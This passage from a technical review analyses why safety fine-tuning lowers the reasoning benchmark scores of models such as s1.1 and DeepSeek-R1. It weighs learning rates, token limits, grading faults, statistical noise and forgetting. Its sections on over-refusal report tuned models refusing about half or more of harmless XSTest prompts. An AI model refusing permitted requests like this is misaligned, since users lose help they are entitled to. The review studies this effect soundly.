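This last figure conflicts with the paper's other experiment. Both experiments trained on 600 original examples with none rewritten, but one gives 16.4% and the other 29.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The two figures could come from different benchmarks, but both appear to be MATH-500 scores, since training on 600 rewritten examples gave 66.4%, close to the 65.6% on MATH-500 after 1,000. If they are, the 12.6-point gap is nearly five standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. A different draw of 600 examples, or a different random order during training, may have caused it. A study that trains each model once would then have a source of error larger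 than many of the losses it reports.

RealSafe-R1 and SafeChain used far more training examples than Huang and colleagues and found much smaller losses, so the number of examples can't explain the differences between studies. More examples seem to do harm mainly when they all repeat the same short refusal.

The number of epochs can't explain the difference either, since STAR-1 and Huang and colleagues both used five. The learning rate fits the results better. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both used 5 × 10⁻⁵, five to ten times the rate in the other studies. With their optimizer, AdamW, a single update typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so a rate five times as high lets the weights move about five times as far in the same number of updates.

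STAR-1 allows only a rough comparison of learning rates, because the models and benchmarks also differed. Five epochs on its 1,000 examples lowered the score of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model by 3.0 points at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, and that of s1.1-7B by 17.1 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Zhang, Loye and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed only the learning rate on a single model, and higher rates lowered its reasoning scores. But a low rate does not always prevent harm, since training on refusals without reasoning badly damaged their 32-billion-parameter model even at 5 × 10⁻⁶.

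Xie and colleagues found no loss when they trained on rewritten DirectRefusal examples with a form of LoRA, which adds small trainable components and leaves the original weights fixed. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the average score rose from 57.8% before tuning to 59.2%. It's hard to attribute this result to either LoRA or the rewriting, because the matching run on the original examples appears to have failed. Its scores on all three safety tests are identical to the untuned model's.

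Refusal takes very little training. With only ten examples, Xie and colleagues raised s1.1-7B's average share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. On BeaverTails, the harmful questions that Huang and colleagues used, 3.1% of answers were harmful after training on ten STAR-1 examples, compared with 17.1% after training on 1,000. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety tuning mostly activates knowledge the model already has.

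Xie and colleagues give only safety and over-refusal results for the ten-example models, so we can't tell whether training on so few examples also spares the model's reasoning. These models refused between 48% and 70% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the untuned model had refused none.

### Token limits and answer checks

Some of the measured loss may come from the tests' limits on response length. Xie and colleagues stopped every response at 5,000 tokens, including the chain of thought. On recent editions of AIME, the two open reasoning models in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) averaged 17,000 to 19,000 tokens per answer. The limit probably explains why the untuned s1.1-32B solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 in Xie and colleagues' test but 12 in Huang and colleagues' test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert,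 Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models with a range of limits and found that short ones lowered scores on every benchmark they used.

A token limit can hide a loss in reasoning as well as exaggerate it. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems before safety tuning, but needs more than 5,000 tokens for a third of those solutions. With a 5,000-token limit, it scores 40%. If safety tuning shortens its reasoning so that it solves only 45%, all within the limit, then a 15-point loss looks like a 5-point gain.

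Faulty grading can do the opposite. Xie and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary model from which s1.1-7B was made, and it scored 19.2% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1% for the same model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 75.5% on the full MATH collection. Huang and colleagues' scores for the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model are also lower than those in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the s1 models, but the gap is smaller.

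| Ordinary model | Benchmark | Score in safety study | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 19.2 (Xie and colleagues) | 77.1 (Hochlehnert and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 60.4 (Xie and colleagues) | 91.6 (Qwen) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA | 23.7 (Xie and colleagues) | 36.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 57.4 (Xie and colleagues) | 56.3 (Qwen) |
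| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 65.2 (Huang and colleagues) | 84.0 (Muennighoff and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GPQA | 40.4 (Huang and colleagues) | 49.0 (Muennighoff and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 16.7 (Huang and colleagues) | 26.7 (Muennighoff and colleagues) |

The token limit is an unlikely cause, because ordinary Qwen models write fairly short solutions. More plausibly, the test marked many correct answers wrong, for example because the model wrote them in an unexpected place or form. Xie and colleagues graded the answers with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which should be able to match answers written in different forms, so the error may come from an earlier step, such as the prompt or the extraction of the final answer.

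The untuned s1.1-7B doesn't seem to have had this problem on MATH-500, since its score of 81.4% is close to the 80.8% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. The fault could therefore exaggerate the safety tax by lowering the score after tuning but not the score before. The test credited the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with only about a quarter of the answers it should have got right. If safety tuning changed only the form of s1.1-7B's answers, and the test again missed three quarters of the correct ones, the score would fall from 81.4% to about 20%. After R1-ACT, it was 20.0%. The match is probably a coincidence, but a grading fault could be big enough to produce the whole drop.

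Rewriting the safety examples in the model's own words could also reduce the measured loss, because the model may then keep stating its answers in its usual way, which lets the test find them.

The MMLU-Pro scores are better evidence that the model gave no answer that the test could read on many questions. A model that merely reasons badly should do about as well as guessing, which gives about 10% with ten options, but s1.1-7B scored 4.3% after R1-ACT and 7.6% after the rewritten STAR-1. Training on R1-ACT may directly cause missing answers, since its 859 harmful examples end with an empty answer.

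Two measurements of nearly the same experiment also suggest that grading affects the measured loss. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues each tuned s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of epochs. Both tuned models answered 70 of GPQA's 198 questions correctly, but one scored 48.8% on MATH-500 and the other 74.4%. If the models were very different, their GPQA scores would probably differ too. Mathematical expressions are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers, so grading is a likely source of the 26-point gap. The loss on MATH-500 was still substantial in both studies, at 43 points in one and 18 in the other.

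### Chance

The main alternative explanation for small losses is chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions someone might have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference of more than about two standard errors roughly one time in twenty.

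On AIME 2024, s1.1-32B solved 12 of 30 problems before safety tuning and 9 after SafeChain. The standard errors are √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or 8.9 points, and √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 points. Together they give 12.2 points, which is more than the 10-point drop. The same calculation for all of Huang and colleagues' results on this model gives:

| Safety data | Benchmark | Questions | Before → after (%) | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) | Drop in standard errors |
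|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | AIME 2024 | 30 | 40.0 → 30.0 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| SafeChain | GPQA Diamond | 198 | 58.6 → 51.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| SafeChain | MATH-500 | 500 | 91.6 → 87.4 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| DirectRefusal | AIME 2024 | 30 | 40.0 → 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| DirectRefusal | GPQA Diamond | 198 | 58.6 → 35.4 | 23.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| DirectRefusal | MATH-500 | 500 | 91.6 → 48.8 | 42.8 | 2.6 | 16.7 |

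Chance can't explain the collapse after DirectRefusal. The loss after SafeChain is less certain, and the largest drop is the least convincing. Huang and colleagues' average of the three benchmarks fell by 7.1 points, or 1.6 standard errors, but that average gives AIME's 30 problems as much weight as MATH-500's 500. When every question counts equally, the model's score fell from 586 of 728 before SafeChain to 548 after, a drop of 5.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors. SafeChain therefore probably reduced this model's accuracy.

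These standard errors are too large in one respect, because they ignore that both models answered the same questions and that a question hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes the noise they share. If the correlation between the two sets of answers were 0.5, the drop on MATH-500 would be 3.0 standard errors instead of 2.2. The real correlation can't be calculated from the published averages because it depends on individual answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that on HumanEval, question-by-question comparison can reduce the standard error from about 4 points to 1 or 2 if the models also answer each question many times.

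But the formula also leaves out some sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that held here, the drop on MATH-500 would shrink from 2.2 standard errors to between 0.9 and 1.3.

One source of variation is the random seed, which determines the random choices a model makes as it writes. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored from 41.7% to 61.7% on AIME 2024 depending on the seed. This range is nearly as wide as the spread between safety teams' scores for the same untuned model. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points over ten seeds, so the difference between two single runs of one unchanged model would have a standard deviation of about 9 points.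 Moving the model to different hardware shifted its AIME score by up to 6 points.

On MATH-500, by contrast, the same model's scores varied by only 0.3 points between seeds, so a repeatable four-point fall there is much better evidence of a real loss than a ten-point fall on one run of AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Even averages over eight answers per problem can vary by several points. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-1.7B's average on AIME 2024 ranged from 42.9% to 47.5%.

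Some evaluators avoid random choices by always taking the most probable next token, as Muennighoff and colleagues do by default. Miller advises against this as a way to reduce noise. It makes scores repeatable, but small changes in the model can cause large changes in them. Suppose a model correctly answers "true" to a question 55% of the time, and a little further training lowers this to 45%. Its expected score on that question falls by 10 points with random sampling, but from 100% to 0% when the most probable token is always taken.

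Safety tuning also involves chance, so repeating the test on one tuned model can't show whether another tuning run would give the same result. The unexplained gap between 16.4% and 29.0% is a reason to doubt that it would.

### Refusing the benchmark questions

A tuned model may also fail a problem because it refuses to answer. Xie and colleagues found that when models tuned on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 refused harmless prompts, they relied heavily on phrases from their training data, such as "I should not answer this question". Similar refusals on a mathematics test would lower a model's score.

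*Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* attributes over-refusal after safety tuning to training data that quotes explicit safety rules, which it says creates a rigid association between remembering a rule and refusing. STAR-1 quotes such rules, and s1.1-7B refused 51% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on it. But training on DirectRefusal, which cites no rules, led to a rate of 50%, so rules can't be the whole cause.

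A lack of harmless examples seems at least as important. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes 100 harmless requests, the model refused 19% of the harmless prompts. After training on ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful, it refused 56%. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that existing remedies for over-refusal tend to weaken refusal of harmful requests too.

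Over-refusal doesn't explain the pattern of losses well. DirectRefusal and STAR-1 made s1.1-7B refuse about equally often on XSTest, but one lowered its reasoning score by 39 points and the other by 17. R1-ACT caused far fewer refusals than either but lowered the score by 37. RealSafe-R1's 7-billion-parameter model is an even clearer case. It refused most of XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous, but lost only about one point on reasoning tests, so it evidently still attempted the reasoning problems.

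Refusals would also have to be extremely common to explain the largest drops. If s1.1-7B solved problems as well as before whenever it didn't refuse, it would have to refuse 87% of MATH-500 to fall from 81.4% to 10.2%. That seems unlikely for a model that refused only half of a set of questions chosen to sound harmful. It is more plausible that refusals have a smaller effect on GPQA, where some of the chemistry and biology questions may resemble dangerous requests.

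### Which explanations experiments have tested

The best-tested explanation is the absence of reasoning in the safety data, because Jiang and colleagues and Zhang, Loye and colleagues both changed only the responses, not the prompts. Higher learning rates and more copies of the same short refusal also increased the loss in experiments, though each result comes from a single model. Xie and colleagues' rewriting experiment shows that the wording of safety examples matters a great deal. It doesn't establish distance as the reason, because rewriting also changed how varied the examples were and possibly how the model stated its answers.

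Grading faults and refusals of benchmark questions could explain only some of the scores. Testing these explanations would take little work compared with training another model. Someone would have to read a few hundred of the tuned models' failed answers and count how many were wrong, unfinished, unreadable to the grader or refusals.

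## Safety tuning of models that went through reinforcement learning themselves

Few teams have published reasoning scores for a model that they safety-tuned after it had learned to reason through its own RL. Latif and colleagues tuned VibeThinker-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. Sun and colleagues gave the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 another round of RL. For *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft retuned the same model with SFT.

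The table gives the results. Each team used its own safety tests, so the unsafe rates aren't comparable between teams. "Evolution strategies" is a method that improves a model by trying random changes to its weights.

| Starting model | Further training | Unsafe responses, before → after (%) | Capability, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | Evolution strategies with an anchor, 30 prompts | 15.4 → 9.9 | MATH-200: 93.0 → 92.5 |
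| VibeThinker-3B | Evolution strategies without an anchor, 30 prompts | 15.4 → 13.8 | MATH-200: 93.0 → 91.5 |
| VibeThinker-3B | GRPO, 1,000 prompts | 15.4 → 15.2 | MATH-200: 93.0 → 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SAVeR² (RL), 15,000 prompts | 5.4 → 1.2 | MMLU: 86.6 → 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MAI-DS-R1 (SFT), about 460,000 examples | Lower, shown only in charts | "On par", shown only in charts |

### VibeThinker-3B

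In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming and used SFT to teach it several solutions to each problem, written by stronger models. They then trained it with RL on mathematics, programming and science, in that order. Next they collected correct solutions from the checkpoints saved after each RL stage and used SFT to train a single model on them. A last round of RL rewarded the model for following instructions. The finished model averages 94.3% on AIME 2026 over 64 attempts at each problem.

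VibeThinker-3B is therefore a mixed case. Xu and colleagues describe the model that learned from the collected solutions only as "a unified student model". If it was the last RL checkpoint, the finished model's weights went through reasoning RL directly. If it was an earlier SFT checkpoint, the finished model is closer to a distilled one whose teachers were later versions of that checkpoint. Their benchmark tables cover only the finished model, so they don't show whether the SFT stage eroded any of the skill gained through RL.

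Latif and colleagues tuned this model with evolution strategies. At each step they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to each copy's weights, and had each copy answer ten prompts. They then moved the model's weights in the direction of the noise in the copies that scored well. In the main version, an anchor pulled every weight 0.5% of the way back to its original value at each step.

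Latif and colleagues used only 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, graded the safety of both the answer and the chain of thought for harmful requests, and the helpfulness of the answer for harmless ones. A response without a final answer scored zero. The researchers trained the model with a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests, then removed that prompt for the test.

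On 200 new harmful prompts with eight responses each, the anchored method lowered the unsafe rate by 5.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 7.6). The model solved 185 of the 200 competition problems in MATH-200 instead of 186.

The loss of one problem is indistinguishable from no loss, but the true loss could be moderate. Treating the two scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of 2.6 points, so the result is compatible with a true loss of five points. Latif and colleagues also trained only one model per method and tested reasoning only on MATH-200. Its problems are easier than the AIME problems on which VibeThinker-3B does so well, so damage to the hardest reasoning might not show up in the scores.

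The anchor may have done little to protect mathematical ability, since the model solved 183 problems without it, only two fewer than with it. The benefit to safety was clearer, with an unsafe rate 3.8 points lower in the anchored model. This is a little surprising, because pulling the model towards its old weights should also limit the change that training is meant to produce. Latif and colleagues suggest that the anchor limits random drift when rewards are noisy.

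The safety gain is itself somewhat uncertain, because the same judge model graded responses in both training and testing, and Latif and colleagues had already evaluated earlier runs on the same 200 test prompts. They also did not measure over-refusal. Their test on harmless requests counted refusals as safe, so a model that refused every request would have passed.

#### Why GRPO lost ten problems

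The GRPO run had the opposite result. Safety barely changed, and the mathematics score fell by five points. The original model solved 16 problems that the GRPO model missed, and the GRPO model solved 6 that the original missed. If neither model were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so the loss is plausible but not certain.

Most of the loss came from unfinished responses. The GRPO model gave no final answer on 14 of the 16 problems that only the original model solved. Across the test, it left 49 problems without a final answer, compared with 23 to 26 for the other three models. It seems to have become worse at finishing its answers, but not necessarily at mathematics.

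The grading complicates this further. The original model got only 14 problems wrong but left at least 23 without a final answer, so the checker must have marked at least nine of those responses correct, presumably by finding the answers in the chain of thought. A stricter checker would have given every model a lower score and might have changed the gaps between them.

A short token limit during training is one possible reason for the unfinished answers. Latif and colleagues cut off responses at 3,072 tokens, while VibeThinker's original RL training had allowed about 64,000. Xu and colleagues had found that starting RL with a tight limit weakened the model's long reasoning, and that raising the limit later did not fully restore it. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because the evolution strategies runs used the same limit and their models left at most three more problems unfinished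 than the original model. The evolution strategies models' responses to the training prompts became about a quarter shorter, while the GRPO model's stayed about the same length.

The GRPO run also had a KL penalty, and its measured divergence stayed below about 0.0019 per token. For a response of 1,000 tokens, however, the bound from Luo and colleagues is √(1,000 × 0.0019/2), or about 0.97, which would allow accuracy to change by up to 97 percentage points. The penalty also applied only to the safety training prompts, with the protective system prompt in place, so it didn't directly limit changes in how the model does mathematics.

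These runs don't establish that evolution strategies preserve reasoning better than RL does. The GRPO run used 1,000 prompts instead of 30, with four harmful prompts for every harmless one instead of equal numbers. It also generated 19,200 training responses, while each evolution strategies run generated 90,000. Latif and colleagues had first tried GRPO on the smaller set, but it didn't make the model safer. They leave a comparison with SFT on matched data to future work, so their experiment doesn't test the usual form of safety tuning.

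### DeepSeek-R1 after more RL

DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer case because DeepSeek ran large-scale RL on the model's own weights. Sun and colleagues started with a brief SFT warm-up on safety examples, then ran 500 steps of RL on 1,024 Ascend processors.

The share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8% on Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that also checks the chain of thought. The share of responses whose reasoning passed that check rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The training therefore changed how the model reasoned about harmful requests, most of which it already refused.

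Sun and colleagues report only one capability score for this model, MMLU, which fell by 1.3 points. It is unclear which version of the test they used, because they cite the MMLU-Pro paper in the main text but describe the original MMLU in the appendix. Both versions have more than 12,000 questions. If they used a full set, the fall is about three standard errors and probably not due to chance in the choice of questions.

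A small drop in a model's MMLU score is little evidence of how its mathematics or programming has changed. MMLU depends heavily on factual knowledge, and a model can be strong in mathematics but weaker in knowledge. VibeThinker-3B scores 91.4% on AIME 2025, above the 87.5% of an updated DeepSeek-R1, but 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, below that model's 81.0%. After safety tuning, a model's MMLU score could change because it lost facts, altered its answer format or refused sensitive questions, even if it could still carry out long derivations. The score could also change little while the model's AIME score fell sharply.

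Sun and colleagues do report a mathematics score for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a much smaller reasoning model. It scored 95.4% on MATH-500 before their safety training and 95.0% after, a difference of two problems. The share of jailbreak prompts it handled safely rose from 84% to 100%. This is encouraging, but Alibaba made the smaller Qwen3 models largely by distillation, so the result may not be evidence about skills learned through RL.

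Sun and colleagues mix reasoning problems into the safety training, so the training continues to reward correct answers. Their results are evidence about whether a developer can add safety while maintaining reasoning, not about whether safety data would erode reasoning if the developer did nothing to protect it.

### DeepSeek-R1 after more SFT

MAI-DS-R1 (Microsoft, April 2025) is the closest full-scale example of the ordinary procedure, SFT on safety data after RL. The training set had about 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples from Tulu 3, a public collection of training data, and about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics where people had reported biased answers from R1. Safety examples made up about a quarter of the total.

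Microsoft tested mathematical reasoning, common sense, programming and other abilities, and describes the retuned model as performing on par with R1. It also reports less harmful output on 320 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. It shows the scores only in charts, without error bars or a table. A loss like the 31 points that Huang and colleagues measured would be hard to describe as parity, so one can conclude that no collapse occurred, but a loss of two or three points could easily fit that description.

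If the parity is real, the source of the training text may help explain it. DeepSeek-R1 itself wrote the chains of thought and answers used to train Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*. SFT changes a model most when the training text contains tokens the model would rarely write, so R1's own text should change it less than text from another source would.

This explanation is uncertain. Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting even when a model learned from correct answers it had written itself before training began. R1 also tended to block many of the sensitive questions, so Microsoft presumably had to prompt it in an unusual way to get useful answers, which would make those answers less typical of the model. Another possible explanation is that the examples kept R1's long form of reasoning. A run trained on short refusals or another model's text could have distinguished between these explanations,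 but Microsoft published none.

Perplexity, an AI search company, had also retuned DeepSeek-R1 with SFT, to make it answer politically sensitive questions that it had avoided. Teaching the resulting model, R1 1776, to refuse less was nearly the opposite of safety tuning, but the SFT still came after RL. The model can therefore help separate the effects of SFT after RL from the effects of learning to refuse.

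Microsoft compared the two retuned models and found R1 1776 slightly weaker overall, with a "significant regression" on the Chinese version of MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages. This suggests that SFT can lower an RL-trained model's reasoning scores even when the new data does not teach refusal. The evidence is thin because the comparison comes from a competitor and the text does not give the size of the loss.

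A change in how the model wrote or formatted its Chinese answers seems a more likely explanation for the regression than a loss of mathematical skill, because MGSM's problems are very easy for a model of R1's ability and Microsoft mentions a regression only in Chinese. In either case, a developer who tested only in English would have missed it.

### The missing comparison

None of these cases shows whether skills learned through RL erode more or less easily than skills learned through distillation. Comparing VibeThinker-3B's half-point loss with s1.1-32B's 31-point loss would be misleading, because the models differ in size, starting safety, training data and method as well as in how they learned to reason.

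A direct test would train two copies of one base model to reason, one through RL and the other through SFT on another model's solutions. The experimenter would stop training when both scored the same on each benchmark, then tune both on the same safety data with the same settings. If the RL copy lost less reasoning accuracy, that would support the idea that RL leaves a skill close to what the base model could already do. A larger loss would support the idea that training on text the model didn't write easily disrupts what RL has refined.

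The first half of this is feasible. In *SRFT*, Fu and colleagues trained the same base model separately with SFT and with RL, and the two models scored nearly the same on MATH-500 (83.0% and 83.6%). They didn't then train either model on refusals.

Equal scores would not make the two copies equal in every way that matters:

- **Length of reasoning.** The distilled copy might write much longer solutions than the RL copy. One-line refusals could then damage it more simply because it has more length to lose.
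- **Source of the safety text.** If DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the reasoning examples and the refusals, the refusals would look familiar to the distilled copy and foreign to the RL copy. The experimenter could repeat the test with refusals that each copy had written itself.
- **Amount of safety learned.** The same data might make one copy refuse 95% of harmful requests and the other only 70%. Comparing their reasoning at equal refusal rates would be fairer than comparing them after an equal number of updates.

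It would also help to have a control group in which both kinds of model train on harmless questions with answers as short as the refusals. If their mathematics performance fell just as much, the cause would be training on short text rather than safety.

The experiment would need more measurements than most safety papers make. On MATH-500, a score near 83% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Comparing two drops in score involves four such scores, so the standard error of the comparison is about 3.4 points. The drops would have to differ by almost seven points to be distinguishable from chance. Sampling several answers per problem and comparing results question by question would reduce the standard error. The experimenter would also have to repeat the safety tuning with different random seeds.

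Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, already includes some of the necessary models. It has a 7-billion-parameter base model, a version called Think-SFT that learned to reason from examples, and several "RL-Zero" versions trained with RL directly from the base model. Latif and colleagues measured the safety of all these models but did not tune them.

In their results on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, 35.1% of the answers from the RL-Zero model for mathematics were unsafe, compared with 8.9% for Think-SFT. To become fully safe, the RL-Zero model would have to diverge from its current outputs by at least ln(1/0.649), or about 0.43, and Think-SFT by only about 0.09. Training both on the same safety data would therefore have to change the RL model much more. If it also lost more of its reasoning ability, the cause could be that larger change rather than the way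 it had learned to reason. An experimenter would first have to make the two models similarly safe, without using the kind of training being tested.

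## Whether the skill is lost or only unused

A lower score may not mean a lost skill, as with VibeThinker-3B's unfinished answers. A safety-tuned model may also score lower because it reasons too briefly, refuses, or writes its answer in a form the checker misses, and each cause leaves different signs.

| What changed | What the answers look like | What else would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little reasoning | Much shorter chains of thought on the same problems | Accuracy holds up where the length hasn't changed |
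| Unfinished answers | No final answer at the token limit | A higher limit restores the score |
| Refusals | An apology in place of a solution | Accuracy is normal on the problems the model attempts |
| Unreadable answers | The right result in an unexpected place or form | A lenient checker restores the score |
| Lower reliability | Some attempts right, others wrong | Accuracy over many attempts stays high, and brief retraining restores the score |
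| Lost ability | Full-length attempts that go wrong | Accuracy stays low over many attempts, and retraining is slow |

A lenient checker accepts the right answer anywhere in the response. It can also be wrong, because a long chain of thought may mention the right answer and then reject it. Experimenters should therefore score the model with both a strict and a lenient checker, before and after tuning.

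### Many attempts at each problem

Giving a model several attempts at each problem can show whether it has become unreliable or no longer finds a solution. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose two safety-tuned models both have a pass@1 of 40% on ten problems. The first solves each problem in 40% of its attempts, while the second always solves four of the problems and never solves the other six. With eight attempts, the first model's expected pass@8 is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%, while the second model's is still 40%.

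If a problem has more than k attempts, the pass@k estimate averages over every way of choosing k of them. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

A model given many attempts can get a question right by luck. On GPQA, where each question has four options, random guessing would give a pass@16 of 99%. Guessing is less likely to work in mathematics, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, still checked the reasoning behind a base model's correct answers to 25 GSM8K questions that it had answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of these questions, at least one chain of thought was sound.

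A high pass@k after safety tuning doesn't prove that a skill from RL has survived, because the model may have had a high pass@k before RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Before RL, the model's pass@1 on these problems was 23.5%, but it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. If safety tuning undid everything RL had achieved, pass@64 on these problems would still be 100%. A fair test therefore compares the model before RL, after RL and after safety tuning.

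Unfinished answers should be counted separately from wrong ones. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) does this by splitting accuracy into the share of answers a model finishes within the token limit and the share of finished answers that are correct. Suppose a model finishes 90% of its answers before safety tuning and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 72%. After tuning, it finishes 60% and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 45%. Of the 27-point drop, 22.5 points (0.30 × 0.75) come from finishing fewer answers and 4.5 points (0.90 × 0.05) come from lower accuracy on finished answers.

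Yang applied this kind of split to 20 models before and after reasoning RL rather than safety tuning. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Yang also selected problems on which RL had improved both finishing and accuracy at the 4,000-token limit. The starting models scored 44% on these problems and the RL models scored 68%. The starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens, so most of the original gap came from running out of tokens.

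Separating finished from unfinished answers is less useful for a model that reasons too briefly. A four-word chain of thought always finishes, so the loss would appear as lower accuracy on finished answers. To detect overly brief reasoning, experimenters also have to compare the length of the reasoning.

### What safety-tuning experiments report

Few safety-tuning papers seem to report pass@k or the length of mathematical reasoning before and after tuning. Huang and colleagues mainly report accuracy and harmfulness scores, and their example of shortened reasoning concerns a harmful question, not a mathematics problem. *ThinkSafe* sampled eight answers to each reasoning problem, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and reported the average accuracy. Pass@8 could be calculated from the same answers without further sampling.

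Latif and colleagues come closer, since they counted VibeThinker-3B's unfinished answers. But they compared response lengths only on the safety-training prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model's mathematical reasoning became shorter.

One approach is to control the length of the model's reasoning. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes safety tuning for L1-Exact-1.5B, a small reasoning model that accepts a target length for its chain of thought. Each SafeChain prompt comes with a random target of 0 to 4,000 tokens, and the RL reward combines safety with keeping to the target. Testing such a model on mathematics at the same target lengths before and after tuning could show whether a drop in accuracy comes from shorter reasoning or worse reasoning.

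### Spurious forgetting

Without such measurements, the clearest evidence that a model can keep an ability it no longer shows comes from experiments on facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0). Next, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people (Task 1).

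Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at various points, briefly retrained them on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the copy from the end of Task 1. Retraining on one person's birthday can't reveal another person's, so the model must have kept the facts it was failing to recall.

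Zheng and colleagues conclude that lost performance often reflects a loss of "task alignment" rather than of knowledge. They use the term to mean the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task, not safety alignment. They traced much of the disruption to the model's lowest layers. Keeping those layers fixed during Task 1 raised final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44%, but the model still failed to use most of the stored facts.

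They also saw a similar pattern when they trained an ordinary model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on eight tasks in sequence, including programming and mathematical reasoning. Accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during later training. This is weaker evidence than the recovery test, because later tasks may teach some of the same skills.

The large losses in *Safety Tax* may reflect skill that was erased rather than unused, even though the training took only ten minutes. s1.1-32B had learned its long reasoning from only about 1,000 worked solutions, so training on 1,000 refusals could plausibly undo it. Xie and colleagues also cite spurious forgetting, but to explain why a few examples are enough to teach refusal, not to explain lost reasoning.

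#### Hidden and eroded facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that fine-tuning can hide knowledge and erase it at the same time. They pretrained a small model on two groups of invented people whose answers came from separate lists. For example, the first group's hometowns might come from a list containing Boston and Denver, and the second group's from a list containing Paris and Rome. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though those people never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

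The collapse happened because fine-tuning raised the scores of all the answers on the second list together. Suppose that for one person in the first group, the model gives Boston, the correct answer, a score of 5, Denver a score of 3, and Paris a score of 1. If fine-tuning adds 6 to the score of every city on the second list, including Paris, then Paris has the highest score, 7. Boston still scores higher than Denver, so the information about this person is still in the model.

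Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average score change from every old fact's score. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact. A single accuracy score can't distinguish the two processes. The collapse was also deeper at higher learning rates, so some of the extra loss that high rates cause in safety tuning might also be loss of access.

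In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, recall of old facts recovered when the new facts were arbitrary, such as an invented person's employer, but not when they followed a pattern, such as a type of product hinting at its manufacturer. In the second case, the shared shift kept helping the model with the new facts, so training never reversed it. Palit and colleagues showed that most of the old facts were still stored.

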